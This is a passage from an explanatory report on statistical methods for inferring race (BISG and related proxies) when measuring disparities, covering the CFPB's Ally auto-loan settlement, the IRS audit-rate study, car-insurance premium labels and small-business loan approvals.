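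The CFPB suggested that BISG overcounted minorities because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population described by the census tables. In 2010, 12% of American adults were Black, compared with 6% of mortgage applicants.

Baines and Courchane ran a similar test on about 292,000 mortgage applications and got worse results. BISG overestimated the number of Black applicants by 41%, Hispanic applicants by 1% and Asian applicants by 4%. With an 80% cutoff, it correctly identified 24% of Black applicants. It was more likely to miss Black and Hispanic applicants with high incomes and credit scores, and Argyle and Barber later found a similar pattern among voters.

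They then tested how these errors affect a measured disparity, which the CFPB had not done. They calculated the gap in interest rates among the roughly 190,000 applications that became loans, first with recorded race and then with BISG probabilities in the kind of regression the CFPB used. Neither calculation controlled for credit scores or any other factor.

| Difference from white borrowers, in percentage points | Recorded race | BISG |
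|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.141 | +0.264 |
| Hispanic | +0.190 | +0.297 |
| Asian | −0.052 | −0.073 |

BISG inflated the Black gap by 87% and the Hispanic gap by more than half. It also overstated the advantage of Asian borrowers, who paid less than white borrowers. The method thus exaggerated differences in both directions, as one would expect if the regression attributed to race some differences that were due to neighborhoods.

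This is the best evidence against the CFPB's figures, but it doesn't show that the Ally gaps were 87% too high. The overcount depends on how far a lender's customers differ from the general population, so an estimate from mortgage borrowers may not hold for car buyers. In a 2012 government survey that Baines and Courchane cite, Black households were 13.0% of all households but made 6.0% of financed new-car purchases and 14.4% of financed used-car purchases. The used-car share had been below their population share in the two previous years, so it is unclear from the survey how large an overcount to expect in a mixed portfolio like Ally's.

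The car dealers' association, NADA, complained that the CFPB had publicly rejected the industry study without explaining why. In draft talking points published by the Republican staff, the CFPB's explanation was that mortgage applicants are unrepresentative and the overcount might be smaller elsewhere. But in another internal document, CFPB staff admitted that they did not know whether BISG overcounted minorities in the car market. Patrice Ficklin, who led the CFPB's fair-lending office, had also noticed an inconsistency in a draft of the validation report, in which the CFPB treated mortgage records as the standard of accuracy where BISG came close to them and as unrepresentative where it did not.

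Even so, BISG predicted recorded race best among the public methods that Zhang (2018) compared in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, using mortgage data at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The CFPB's staff believed that some commercial methods were more accurate, but the agency explained in *Supervisory Highlights* (2014) that it used only public data so that lenders could repeat its calculations without buying a private database.

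The Republican staff most prominently cited a different figure, that BISG could identify only 19 of every 100 Black applicants. It came from one lender's test on its own mortgage data, which Ficklin reported to the CFPB's director in 2014. Counting people as "identified" requires a probability cutoff, which the CFPB's regression did not use, so the 20% and 41% overcounts are more relevant to the Ally estimate.

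### What else could explain the gap

Even with perfect records of race, the parties would have disagreed about which loans to compare. The CFPB argued that Ally had already accounted for a borrower's credit risk in its own rate, so risk could not also justify the dealer's mark-up. The CFPB generally would not adjust for such factors a second time unless a lender showed a legitimate business need, and it concluded that Ally had not provided adequate evidence for the adjustments Ally wanted.

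In a November 2014 memo about three other lenders, CFPB staff reported that adjusting for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new or used cut the Black and Hispanic gaps by about half. The gaps for Asian borrowers stayed the same or grew. The CFPB's argument is reasonable about pricing, since a dealer who bears no credit risk has no obvious reason to charge for it. It is weaker as support for the Ally order's statement that the differences were "based on race", because some of them may have come from the kinds of cars and loans that different groups chose.

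A gap can also appear when every dealer treats its own customers alike. In an example from the Republican staff, one dealer has 80 Hispanic and 20 white customers and marks up every loan by 2.5 points. Another has 20 Hispanic and 80 white customers and never adds a mark-up. In the lender's combined files, Hispanic borrowers pay 1.5 points more on average. The effect was smaller at the three lenders in the 2014 memo, where comparing customers of the same dealer reduced the gaps by only 0.01 to 0.08 points. If the reduction were similar at Ally, most of each gap there (0.20 to 0.29 points) would remain.

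When Ally searched its roughly 12,000 dealers for discrimination, it flagged 21 for possible disparities, compared similar customers at each, and found possible problems at two. The staff treat this as evidence against discrimination, but Ally bought an average of only about 70 eligible loans a year from each dealer, and about 14 of those would have had a minority borrower. With so few loans, even a substantial gap at a single dealer would often be impossible to distinguish from chance.

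The dispute continued after the settlement. Lanning used CFPB data to study more than 7.5 million car loans from 2008 to 2013. He found higher mark-ups for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and attributed the gap between Black and white borrowers to racial prejudice. AFSA, the lenders' trade group, objected in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that he had ignored the methodological problems its own consultants had raised.

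### Who got the checks

To distribute the $80 million, the agencies had to choose individual borrowers, and the probabilities were much less suited to this task. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), by the Republican staff, quotes two CFPB presentations that laid out the options. Under one, a borrower who had paid $200 more than the white average and had a 40% probability of belonging to a minority would get $80. Under the other, everyone above a cutoff probability would get full damages. To reach as many people as the CFPB had estimated were harmed, the cutoff would have to be as low as 30 to 40%. CFPB staff expected some money to go to white borrowers under either option.

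CFPB staff first proposed automatically paying people whose estimated probability of being a minority was above 80%. The Justice Department was "firmly against" this because white borrowers would receive checks, and it considered making everyone confirm their eligibility under penalty of perjury. The CFPB, which had already announced 235,000 victims, calculated that only 36,000 to 143,000 people would be paid if every recipient had to return a form.

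The agencies settled on automatic payment with a higher cutoff. They added together each borrower's probabilities of being Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander, and treated people as follows.

| Combined probability | Letters sent | What the borrower had to do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 201,212 | Nothing | 0.46% opted out |
| 50% to 95% | 218,457 | Sign and return a form | 47.92% returned it |
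| Below 50% | None | Request a form and claim | 94 people claimed |

A senior Justice Department official signed the letters, so the department evidently accepted the compromise. Nobody had to make a sworn statement. Adding the probabilities made sense for a payment open to all three groups, but it had odd results. Someone with a 32% probability of belonging to each group would be paid automatically, while someone with a 94% probability of being Black and almost no probability of being Hispanic or Asian would have to return a form.

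The staff did not say how many white borrowers received checks, and there is no count. The CFPB's mortgage test allows a rough estimate. Among applicants whose BISG probability of being white was below 10%, BISG predicted that 2.5% would be white, but 10.5% were. If that rate applied to Ally's automatic letters, about 21,000 went to white people, while fewer than 1,000 recipients opted out. The true number could well be lower, because Ally's cutoff was stricter and a white borrower qualified if the co-borrower belonged to one of the groups.

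The staff also objected to the definition of "overcharged". Some white borrowers paid more than the white average too, so paying more than that average does not show that a dealer treated someone unfairly. This is a fair criticism of the payments to individuals, but a weaker criticism of the estimated gap, which compared averages.

In the end, 235,319 loans qualified, almost exactly the number announced two years earlier. Rebecca Gelfond, a deputy in the CFPB's fair-lending office, told the committee's staff that this "validated the proxy methodology". It did not, because the CFPB had designed the payment rules with the target in mind, and people in the top group qualified without doing anything. The staff's reply that the CFPB had engineered the result is also overstated, since nobody could have known in advance that 48% of the second group would return the form.

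The staff also contrasted the 419,669 letters with the 235,000 announced victims, but the first figure probably counts people and the second loans. The response rates imply about 305,000 participants, close to the 301,645 borrowers and co-borrowers on the qualifying loans.

Gelfond said the agencies had considered making claimants confirm their race under penalty of perjury but rejected the idea. "We are not in a position to question self-identification of race," she added. That explains why the CFPB did not investigate people who signed a form, but not why it did not require a form from the 201,212 people in the top group. A better defense is that more than half of the people who had to return a form never did, so requiring one from everyone would have left many overcharged borrowers with nothing.

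The administrator mailed checks for between $100 and $520 in January 2016. In *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*, the CFPB asked anyone who had received a check in error to call the administrator. The settlement also required Ally to check its portfolio each year using the agencies' methods and to compensate borrowers if the gaps persisted, so Ally paid about $38.9 million to borrowers with loans from 2014.

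### The law after Ally

In 2018, Congress and President Trump overturned the CFPB's guidance on car lending, which the agency had issued nine months before the Ally settlement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not change, and regulators could still challenge mark-up policies for their disparate impact.

In its April 2026 rule, which took effect in July, the CFPB concluded that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims, because its text forbids discrimination without mentioning the effects of a policy. Regulators had previously allowed these claims by relying on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB now considers insufficient. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral policy as a stand-in for race, intending to favor or disadvantage a group.

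A case like Ally's would now be much harder to bring, because the government would have to prove intent unless the lawsuit filed in October 2026 overturns the rule. BISG shows only how outcomes differ, and CFPB lawyers wrote in a draft memo from October 2013 that disparate impact offered their strongest case. Statistics might still help to prove intent. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that a statistical imbalance alone cannot establish intentional discrimination, but the CFPB left that question to the courts.

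Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using proxy methods to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that guidance on such questions would probably be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. The rule therefore neither forbids lenders from running BISG on their customers nor protects those that do.

In its explanation of the rule, the CFPB also gives cautious lenders a reason to stop analyzing their policies by race. It argues that fear of disparate-impact claims compels them to do this analysis and then perhaps to change the results, which it considers constitutionally suspect. It objects mainly to what a lender might do after the analysis, but a compliance department could easily read the objection as a warning against the analysis itself. Consumer advocates had argued that disparate-impact claims matter most where intent is hard to prove, such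 as in car lending and AI-driven credit models. The CFPB answered that intentional discrimination remains illegal and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. The Court relied partly on the act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race, wording that refers to results. A plaintiff must still identify a policy that caused the disparity. The act also covers home loans, where lenders usually have to ask for applicants' race. So the federal law that still recognizes disparate impact in lending applies mainly to loans where auditors have the least need to infer race.

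Some state laws also impose disparate-impact liability. Lenders asked the CFPB whether they could keep measuring the effects of their policies in order to comply with those laws, and it replied that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise them.

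## Tax audits and car insurance: how labelling errors distort a measured disparity

In the car-loan investigations, nobody could show whether the regression or the weighted average came closer to the true gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both calculations and worked out when the true gap must lie between them. They estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. The range is wide even though the study covered about 148 million returns, because more data of the same kind cannot show which taxpayers were Black.

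### Three ways to calculate a gap

An auditor has an outcome Y for each person, such as 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal, and a probability p that the person belongs to a given group. There are three common ways to combine them.

- **Hard classification:** the group's rate is the sum of Y over everyone labeled as a member ÷ the number of people with that label.
- **Weighted estimate:** the group's rate is the sum of p × Y over everyone ÷ the sum of p over everyone.
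- **Regression on probabilities:** the gap is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from p.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use an example to show how such estimates go wrong. In it, 70 white and 30 Black people apply for loans in a rich neighborhood, and 30 white and 70 Black people apply in a poor one. An auditor who knows only the addresses gives each applicant a 70% probability of being white in the rich neighborhood and 30% in the poor one. Hard classification therefore labels every applicant in the rich neighborhood white and every applicant in the poor one Black.

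The first two lenders below come from Chen and colleagues. The first approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The second favors Black applicants within each neighborhood, approving 80% of Black and 70% of white applicants in the rich one, and 30% of Black and 20% of white applicants in the poor one. The last lender is invented and approves 70% of white and 50% of Black applicants wherever they live.

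| Gap between white and Black approval rates, in percentage points | True | Hard classification | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender looks only at neighborhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Lender favors Black applicants over their neighbors | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 |
| Lender looks only at race | 20 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

No method works for all three lenders. The regression produces an impossible gap of 250 points because it is fitted only to neighborhoods that are 30% and 70% white, and it extends the line between them to people who are certainly Black or certainly white.

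The weighted estimate is correct when race makes no further difference among people with the same name and address, as with the lender that looks only at neighborhood. Chen and colleagues show that the error in a group's weighted rate is

−(average covariance between group membership and outcome, among people with the same name and address) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

If white applicants do better than Black applicants with the same name and address, the covariance is positive for white people and negative for Black people. The weighted estimate is then too low for white people and too high for Black people, so the gap is too small. If Black applicants do better than white applicants with the same name and address, the weighted gap is too large.

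Hard classification has two sources of error. For any group, Chen and colleagues' formula simplifies to

(share of the group's labels that are wrong) × (rate of people wrongly given the label − rate of members correctly given it) − (share of members missed) × (rate of members missed − rate of members correctly labeled)

The second part usually reflects differences between places. If Black people in mostly white areas get more loans than those in mostly Black areas, the method misses the more successful Black applicants and underestimates the Black rate, which widens the measured gap. The gap also widens if white people do better where they are the majority. The first part compares people of different races who received the same label. The gap widens if the Black people among them do better than the white people, and narrows if they do worse. When the two parts have opposite effects, the result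 depends on their sizes.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where race was on record. When race was inferred only from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract, hard classification overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimate understated them. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbors, which on its own would have shrunk the gap measured by hard classification. But Black and Hispanic applicants were approved much less often in tracts where their own group dominated, and this widened the measured gap by more.

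Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label. The 50% cutoff worked better here only because two errors happened to offset each other, so a low cutoff isn't necessarily safer. For the gap between white and Asian applicants, hard classification could overstate or understate the disparity, depending on the cutoff.

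Chen and colleagues suggest that differences between places also explain why earlier studies found that BISG overstated disparities. As the first row of the table shows, the same pattern inflates the disparity estimated by a regression on probabilities, such as the CFPB's in the Ally case.

### Bounding the gap in audit rates

Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included Treasury and IRS economists, estimated race with BIFSG, using first-name figures from mortgage applications. They measured location by census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. First name, surname and location were all available for 73% of returns, and the team used what they had for the rest. The average probability of being Black was 12.2%, which matches the census estimate for that year. "Black" here excludes people who report being Hispanic or multiracial.

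They then showed how far the weighted and regression estimates miss the true gap:

weighted gap = true gap − average Cov(Y, B | b) ÷ Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + average Cov(Y, b | B) ÷ Var(b)

Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability of being Black. Cov(Y, B | b) is positive if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Cov(Y, b | B) is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher b more often. If both covariances are positive on average, the weighted gap is too small and the regression gap too large, so the true gap lies between them. If their signs differ, both estimates can be too large or both too small. For the lender that favored Black applicants, both estimates are larger than the true gap of 10 points.

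There were reasons to expect positive signs for tax audits. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim tax benefits for children may face more audits. Names and addresses would not fully capture this difference. Among Black taxpayers, those with more distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more heavily.

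Elzayn and colleagues found that both signs were positive in about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Voter files from six other states gave similar results. This is good evidence for the overall range, though it covers only registered voters whose records could be matched, in a few states.

The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. In any dataset, the weighted gap is a fixed fraction of the regression gap, and that fraction rises as the predicted race probabilities get closer to 0 and 100%. It is 16% in the two-neighborhood example and about 60% in the tax data. More accurate race predictions would therefore narrow the range between the two estimates.

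The bounds are less reliable for some subgroups. Among North Carolina taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a federal payment to low- and middle-income workers, the true gap slightly exceeded the regression estimate, which was supposed to be the upper limit.

### What the audits were looking for

In the main calculation, 70 to 73% of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the EITC. Other ways of dividing up the gap gave shares from 32% to 83%. Black taxpayers were also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers, but this difference in claiming explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among unmarried men who claimed the credit and had dependents, the audit rate for Black men was more than 4 percentage points higher than for other men.

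An automated program that did not use race chose about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreported tax, so the disparity did not arise simply because they owed more. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the agency's research audits, in which examiners check randomly selected returns almost line by line. Because the errors on these returns were known, the researchers could see which claimants different selection rules would have picked. The table gives weighted estimates for rules that each audit 1.45% of claimants.

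| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the aim is to find all underreported tax rather than only wrongly claimed credits. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who did not qualify. This error was found on the returns of about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and who were disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the IRS's decision to prioritize credit errors is an important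 cause of the gap.

The IRS's selection formula is confidential, so this conclusion rests partly on how closely the simulated rule for predicted overclaims matches the agency's choices. The match is close, and public documents describe the program's purpose as finding people who do not qualify for the credits. However, choosing the largest actual overclaims would have produced a gap of about 1.1 points instead of 2.0, so some of the disparity probably came from how the agency predicted errors rather than from the program's aim.

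Changing the aim would recover more tax but cost more per audit. The IRS spends about $23 on a typical EITC audit, which often consists of letters requesting documents, and $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Under the new aim, such returns would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that total costs would rise almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same.

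### How the IRS responded

The researchers first published their findings in January 2023. In a letter to the Senate that May, the IRS accepted that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate but stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race. It also promised never to use the race probabilities to choose whom to audit. In a second letter that September, the IRS reported that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It planned to cut mail audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two new ways of choosing returns.

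Cutting the number of EITC audits reduces the gap in percentage points, but it doesn't change the relative risk for Black claimants unless the IRS also chooses returns differently. As of December 2024, the IRS had not reported the results of its two tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024). In May 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) confirmed that the IRS had reduced EITC audits. But its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), found that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity.

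### How mixed labels shrink a gap

Tax researchers could use probabilities throughout, but some auditors give everyone a single label. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied what happens when such labels go into a regression, as Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers proposed. They matched 1,851,858 North Carolina voters to the average car-insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They used BIFSG to assign each voter the most likely race and compared it with the race the voter had reported. The table combines Asian, Hispanic and other voters into one group.

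| | Reported Black | Reported white | Reported another group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Black | 280,480 | 82,036 | 17,165 | 379,681 |
| Labeled white | 140,072 | 1,126,267 | 41,613 | 1,307,952 |
| Labeled another group | 13,273 | 29,865 | 121,087 | 164,225 |
| Total | 433,825 | 1,238,168 | 179,865 | 1,851,858 |

The first row shows that 74% of the people labeled Black are Black. Xin and colleagues give this figure as the accuracy for Black voters, but it is the share of "Black" labels that are correct. The first column shows that the method correctly labels only 65% of Black voters and labels 32% of them white. Of the people labeled white, 86% are white, and the method correctly labels 91% of white voters.

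A regression with nothing in it but race labels simply compares the average outcomes of the people with each label. Suppose that everyone in true group k has an average outcome of βₖ, whatever label they receive. The people labeled j then have an average of

(n₁ⱼ × β₁ + n₂ⱼ × β₂ + …) ÷ nⱼ

where n₁ⱼ is the number of people from group 1 with label j, n₂ⱼ is the number from group 2, and nⱼ is the total number with that label. Each coefficient in the regression therefore mixes the true group averages, in proportions that come straight from the confusion matrix.

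By reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters', and the other groups' averages were $2.04 to $3.55 above the white average. If each voter paid their own group's average, the people labeled Black would pay an average of $2.08 more than the true white average, rather than $2.66, because some of them are white. The people labeled white would pay an average of $0.37 above it, mostly because 140,072 of them are Black. The measured gap is the difference between these two figures, $1.71.

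Xin and colleagues prove that mixing groups through mislabeling brings their averages closer together overall under several conditions, one of which is that about as many people are mislabeled in one direction as in the other. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as roughly balanced, but 140,072 Black voters were labeled white and only 82,036 white voters were labeled Black. Their conclusion still holds, because mixtures of averages cannot be more spread out overall than the averages themselves.

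With only two groups, the arithmetic is simpler:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of white labels that are wrong − share of Black labels that are wrong)

Chasalow and colleagues derive the same formula for people living in one place. Among Black and white voters labeled Black or white, 11% of the white labels and 23% of the Black labels are wrong. With these error rates, if a lender approved 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, its approval rate would be 68.9% for people labeled white and 62.3% for people labeled Black. The measured gap would be 6.6 points instead of the true 10. An auditor who knew both error rates could recover the true gap by dividing 6.6 by 0.66. This works only if mislabeled people have the same outcomes as the rest of their own group.

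### Why the measured insurance gap grew

Actual premiums violated that assumption. Xin and colleagues found a gap of $3.42 between the premiums of people labeled Black and those labeled white, 29% larger than the true gap of $2.66. Mixing alone would have reduced the true gap by $0.94, but something else added $1.71.

The likely cause is that the labels use addresses. Like BISG, BIFSG tends to mislabel people who live mostly among another group. A Black voter labeled white therefore usually has the lower premium of a mostly white ZIP code, and a white voter labeled Black has the higher premium of a heavily Black one. As a result, the labels exaggerate a racial gap that comes from differences between places, as they did for the lender that looked only at neighborhood.

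Xin and colleagues tested this in 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters above the number implied by the statewide share, the overcount (people labeled Black minus actual Black voters) grew by about 22. (Their written definition reverses the sign, but their reported averages fit only this reading.) The labeling errors were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment.

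In the main comparison, too, the labels overstated the gap between Black and white voters even after controls were added. Adjusted for age and sex, the gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by label. Adding local economic conditions reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27, which is still an overstatement of about 30%. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps were almost the same under either measure, so a single correction factor would not work for every group.

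These data are particularly likely to show an inflated gap. The premiums are averages for an imaginary driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, rather than what the voters paid. They vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so nearly all of the racial gap must come from where people live. An insurer's own records would also reflect differences between neighbors, such as credit history, and the gap measured from them could be less inflated or even understated. Xin and colleagues did not test the weighted estimate, which should come close to the true gap here because race adds little to predicting these premiums once the ZIP code is known.

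### Corrections and what they assume

An auditor who doesn't know the direction of the errors can calculate every gap consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou developed this method. As Xin and colleagues describe it, it combines data on how race relates to names and addresses with data on how the outcome relates to them. Neither dataset shows how race and the outcome are related among people who share a name and address, so the method considers every possible relationship.

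In the two-neighborhood example, the lender that favored Black applicants approved 73 of 100 people in the rich neighborhood and 27 of 100 in the poor one. An auditor who knew only these totals and the racial makeup of each neighborhood could not rule out any gap from 94 points in favor of white applicants to 14 points in favor of Black ones. This range includes the true gap of 10 points but is too wide to be useful. Elzayn and colleagues found that the same kind of bounds on the tax data could not even show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. They got narrower bounds by assuming the signs of two covariances, which an auditor can check only with a sample of people whose race is known.

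McCartan and colleagues designed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which produces a single estimate instead of a range. It relies on a different assumption from the weighted estimate. BIRDiE allows race to affect the outcome among people with the same surname and address, but it assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics.

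Suppose that, of the people with one surname in a neighborhood, 80% are Black and 54% get loans. Of those with another surname, 20% are Black and 66% get loans. If surname is related to loan approval only through race, the approval rate must be 50% for Black residents and 70% for the others, since only these rates produce both results. BIRDiE uses many surnames at once and can let the rates vary by place. Because it compares surnames within a place, differences between rich and poor areas don't distort the estimate as they do in a regression across a whole city.

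McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG estimate was 16.8 points, while the estimate from their preferred BIRDiE model was 48.8.

Its assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to the name itself, as a landlord might when reading an application. This is a serious limitation because discrimination by name is one of the things auditors look for. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. Asian Americans named Gupta tend to have higher incomes than other Asian Americans, so within this group the surname may predict a loan decision even if the lender ignores it. McCartan and colleagues suggest using information about more specific ethnic groups in such cases.

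Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prove that the regression on probabilities gives the right approval rates if the probabilities are accurate for the applicants and if, among people of the same race, neither surname nor address is linked to the decision. The condition on addresses is hard to believe in lending, since people in richer areas usually have more money and better credit. They cite a simulation by Pace in which the regression was accurate when a lender charged a fee based on race, but badly biased when the fee depended on neighborhood income.

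They solve this by dropping the address and predicting race from the surname alone. Geography can then affect loan decisions without necessarily biasing the result, but the estimate is less precise because surnames separate the groups less well. They also adjust the starting probabilities by income to bring them closer to the applicants' racial makeup.

In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The larger error came from a weighted estimate that used the standard starting probabilities. Because both the estimation method and the starting probabilities changed, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the regression.

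Ordinary confidence intervals also overstate certainty, because standard software treats the estimated probabilities as known. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, use repeated resampling to include the uncertainty in the race predictions. Their intervals reflect random error more accurately but do not correct bias, so an interval can still be centered on the wrong number. In the tax study, the conventional 95% interval for the weighted gap ran from 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, and allowing for errors in the race predictions made it only slightly wider. The true gap could still have been as large as 1.34 points.

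## Small-business loans: surnames tested against photographs

An auditor needs a second source on the race of the same applicants to measure how far inferred labels distort an approval gap. Greenwald and colleagues used LinkedIn, where many business owners post a photograph, in a study circulated in 2023 and published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024. Lenders approved applicants labeled Black from photographs 2.3 percentage points less often than others. When the researchers used BISG labels instead, the gap was 1.3 points. They suggest that lenders have a reason to produce such a discrepancy when regulators use BISG, but their data support this explanation much less strongly than the discrepancy itself.

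### The borrowers and their photographs

The loan decisions date from 2017 to 2019 and came from Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards a small firm's application to several lenders. Lendio did not record rejections directly, but it sent an application to new lenders after the earlier ones had turned it down, so the researchers inferred rejections from these later submissions.

Lendio had no record of race, so the researchers checked their labels on borrowers from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), some of whom had reported their race. The PPP provided government-guaranteed, forgivable loans during the pandemic, and its data include only loans that lenders made.

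The researchers looked for each owner on LinkedIn and kept a match only if the profile listed the right company at the right time. This left about 12,000 Lendio applicants and 28,000 PPP borrowers. The software VGG-Face converted each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. A random forest trained on about 170,000 photographs of startup founders whose race the researchers knew then predicted race from these numbers.

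The model correctly classified 91% of the founders held back for testing, but that overall figure doesn't show how well it recognized Black founders. The software tended to label South Asian people Black, so the researchers screened for South Asian names. Finally, people reviewed every photograph and consulted the LinkedIn profile if the picture was unclear.

Some of the labels were based partly on names and profiles, not just photographs, which probably made them more accurate. An auditor who ran only the software should therefore not expect the same results.

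### What the owners said about themselves

In the PPP data, the photograph labels correlated at 0.87 with self-identified race. Greenwald and colleagues give 0.52 for BISG in their introduction but 0.37 in their main results. The higher figure is probably for the BISG probability. The lower one is for a label they drew at random, so that someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled "Black".

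These random labels missed just over half of the borrowers who identified as Black, and 64% of the borrowers labeled Black did not identify as Black. Together, these two kinds of error outnumbered correct "Black" labels by almost three to one. Some of the errors came from the random draw rather than from BISG. Giving each person the most likely label would have produced fewer errors overall but would probably have missed more Black borrowers.

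In the Lendio data, 38% of the "Black" labels were wrong, with photographs as the only benchmark. This error rate was lower than for the PPP borrowers partly because about 20% of the Lendio applicants were Black, compared with 7% of the PPP borrowers.

Greenwald and colleagues treat neither benchmark as the truth, and the two sometimes disagreed. In 706 cases, a PPP borrower identified as Black but the reviewers thought other people were unlikely to see them as Black. Many Lendio lenders work online and may never see an applicant, so for Lendio applicants the photograph is more useful as a stand-in for self-identified race than as a record of what the lender perceived.

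### Whom BISG misses and whom it wrongly includes

The researchers examined mislabeling among PPP borrowers whom the photograph, BISG or both labeled Black. BISG missed 29% of this group and wrongly labeled another 44% as Black.

The Black owners BISG missed tended to live in richer and whiter areas. The chance that a borrower was a missed Black owner was about 15 percentage points higher where neighborhood income was twice as high, and 27 points lower in areas with an above-median share of Black residents. The people BISG wrongly labeled Black tended to live in poorer areas with more Black residents, where surveys and psychological tests found more prejudice against Black people. Argyle and Barber found a similar relationship between income and missed Black voters.

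The evidence that BISG misses Black people in rich areas is stronger than the evidence that it misses highly educated ones. Borrowers with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely to be Black owners whom BISG missed and 10 points less likely to be wrongly classified as Black, but a bachelor's degree made no difference. Among Lendio applicants, the postgraduate pattern disappeared, while neighborhood income still strongly predicted which Black applicants BISG missed.

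### The approval gap

The table shows the share of Lendio applications that lenders approved.

| | BISG label: Black | BISG label: not Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black by photograph | 5.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Not Black by photograph | 8.7% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| All | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |

Lenders approved the applicants whom BISG wrongly labeled Black about as often as they approved other non-Black applicants. Counting these applicants as Black raised the apparent approval rate for Black applicants from 6.2% to 7.0%.

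After the researchers accounted for the lender, the year and the amount requested, the gap was 1.8 points using photographs and 1.1 using BISG. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so how much BISG understates the gap is uncertain. Adding first names to BISG raised its estimate to 1.6 points, although this test used a somewhat smaller sample. None of these figures measures discrimination, because the data did not include applicants' credit risk.

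Labeling errors alone would shrink the measured gap by about this much. Among Lendio applicants, 38% of the "Black" labels and 11% of the "not Black" labels were wrong, judging by the photographs. If mislabeled people had the same outcomes as others of their race, these error rates would make a true gap of 2.3 points appear to be 1.2.

The choice of estimator also matters. Fisher and colleagues attribute the understatement to the weighted estimate, which was also biased in the tax and insurance studies. They would replace it rather than look for better labels. Greenwald and colleagues did not calculate a weighted estimate for the overall gap, but labels drawn at random give the same answer on average as a weighted estimate would.

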